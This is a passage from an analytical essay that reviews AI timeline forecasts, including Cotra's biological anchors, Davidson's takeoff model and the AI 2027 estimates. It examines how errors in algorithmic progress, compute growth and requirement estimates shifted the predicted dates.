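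On a log scale, about three quarters of the gap comes from algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. The rest comes from computing power. Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending growth and chip prices, but had no term for the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which is enough to explain the remaining quarter. This omission was in the model's structure, so no panel could have corrected it by supplying better values for Cotra's parameters.

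Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet fell. That requirement halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected less progress on a general goal than on a narrow benchmark. According to Alexander's review, later research found that progress was much faster at the frontier than on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where it had slowed because researchers had already made the easy improvements. Measured on a log scale, about 30% of Cotra's error came from her adjustment and the rest from using the AlexNet data.

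Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover that in just under 12 years, reaching the requirement in roughly 2032, while 3.6-fold growth would take almost 22 years, until roughly 2042. Cotra's median was another decade later because her model has the trends slowing over time. The 2032 date assumes that today's growth continues until then.

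At least two readers had noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model might depend on one or two parameters, and noted that little research supported the algorithm forecast. Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for trends instead of distributions. Even his aggressive inputs assumed slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI's estimate. Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as those now common.

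### Objections to the review

Some critics think Alexander is too lenient on the method. A chain of rough estimates works when each error is small. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one factor has no connection to reality, neither does the result. On this view, an anchor based mostly on the nervous systems of ancient worms was a sign that something had gone wrong. The review's answer is that the extreme anchors cancel out. Critics respond that the extreme anchors should still lower confidence in the middle ones, because the same process produced them.

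This objection is strongest against the claim that the model's near-success confirms its anchors. If the requirement is wrong by several orders of magnitude, correcting the trends could still give a plausible date by luck, and Alexander says it is hard to tell good design from good luck. The objection is weaker against the finding about algorithms, because that finding is based on measurements unrelated to worms.

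Critics also dispute what caused the faster progress. Yudkowsky had predicted that a new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Since late 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" that use extra computing power while answering a question. Alexander considers this change too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Alexander's critics reply that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with less than ten times the training compute, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Others defend Cotra by arguing that extra computing at answering time quickly becomes expensive, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

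Data from Epoch AI's dashboard partly support the critics. Its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But faster algorithmic progress and a new approach may be the same change, because effective compute counts any capability gain that doesn't come from more training compute as better algorithms. A definition this broad makes the model hard to refute on this point.

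Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on a more specific objection to the requirement, from a comment by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra judged AI algorithms to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that most of those comparisons had little to do with the AI of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

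The newer data make this problem worse. At the 30% yearly progress that the review attributes to Cotra, twenty years of better algorithms amount to 2.3 OOMs, which is close to the uncertainty she allowed. At 200% a year, they amount to 9.5 OOMs. An estimate that would have been the same in 2000, 2020 and 2040 can't be right for all three years. Anyone who raises the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model therefore also has reason to reconsider the starting requirement, though the data don't show whether to raise or lower it.

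### Davidson's model with newer data

The review says that correcting the inputs gives 2030, but that date comes from Davidson's takeoff model, not biological anchors. It falls within the AI Futures Project's range of the late 2020s or early 2030s for the updated model. The project attributes the earlier date to faster growth in compute and algorithms.

Newer trends are only part of the explanation, because Crox's recalculation also changed the amount of effective compute needed to automate the whole economy.

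| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's trends only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The lower requirement starts from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model has a gap of about six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. The best systems of 2024 were at about 10^27 effective operations, so full automation would need 2 × 10^32, down from Davidson's 10^36. Crox considered any starting share from 1% to 10% plausible, and regarded this change as more debatable than the new trends.

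Changing the requirement accounts for about seven of the eleven years and changing the trends for about four, averaged over the two orders of making the changes. The shift therefore comes mostly from a new judgment about the requirement rather than from data, although evidence about current AI informed that judgment. Changing only the trends puts the date in late 2034, later than the range the AI Futures Project gives. The published figure of 2030 is an average over aggressive, central and conservative scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035.

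*GATE*, which uses the same method for the requirement, gives 2034 for AGI with its median parameters, according to the AI Futures Project.

### The AI 2027 estimates after a year

In April 2025, FutureSearch's median for the superhuman coder was 2032, several years later than those of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the other three moved their forecasts later during 2025. By January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029, and the outside forecast seemed more accurate. The update also reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed.

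The same input looked too optimistic in December 2025, when slow growth in time horizons helped push Lifland's forecast later, but too pessimistic by the following spring. A December judgment about which input was more accurate would therefore have changed.

FutureSearch moved its median only from 2032 to 2031. It still expected the obstacles it had listed in 2025, but was less sure how much they would slow development. Its main evidence was that events had come to resemble the AI 2027 scenario. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became capable at hacking as a side effect of better coding, and Anthropic restricted its release. FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to score. It also changed the date directly instead of giving new estimates for the seven gaps, so the revision can't show which of its original inputs were wrong.

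In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At that pace, the automated coder, which the scenario reaches in 21 months, would arrive between March and October 2027.

The authors graded their own scenario, and some of the grades reflect changes of definition. The pace for AI's effect on research speed was especially low, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect at the scenario's start. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, which does not directly affect how fast AI improves. Leaving that measure out would raise the estimated pace. The scenario also relies on progress accelerating later, so being nearly on schedule in its first year is weak evidence that the acceleration will come.

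The evidence moved in the other direction in November 2026, when the project inferred from METR's report a larger speed-up than the project authors' inputs had made likely. If that inference is right, the insiders' inputs were too cautious about AI's effect on research, although critics had mostly argued the opposite. FutureSearch's forecast of 2031 could still prove closer, since nobody can score the forecast date until the superhuman coder arrives.

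### Later growth and the compute requirement

Early scores can't show that today's growth rates will last. If the cost of the largest training run rose 3.5-fold a year from $490 million in 2025, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030, close to Cotra's spending limit of 1% of US output. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier systems will reach that length around 2027. The superforecasters' average growth rate up to 2050 could therefore be less wrong than their forecasts for 2024 and 2030, though growth would have to slow sharply from a much higher level.

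The compute requirement is harder to test, because data can rule out low values but can't yet distinguish between high ones. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations were equivalent to about 10^29 with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not transform the economy. The short-horizon anchor, at 10^32, is another 1,000 times higher. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest runs would reach it in 2028. Until then, measurements of spending, chips and algorithms can't show whether the requirement is 10^32 or 10^37. Growing from one to the other would take about five years at the current pace, and much longer if growth slows.
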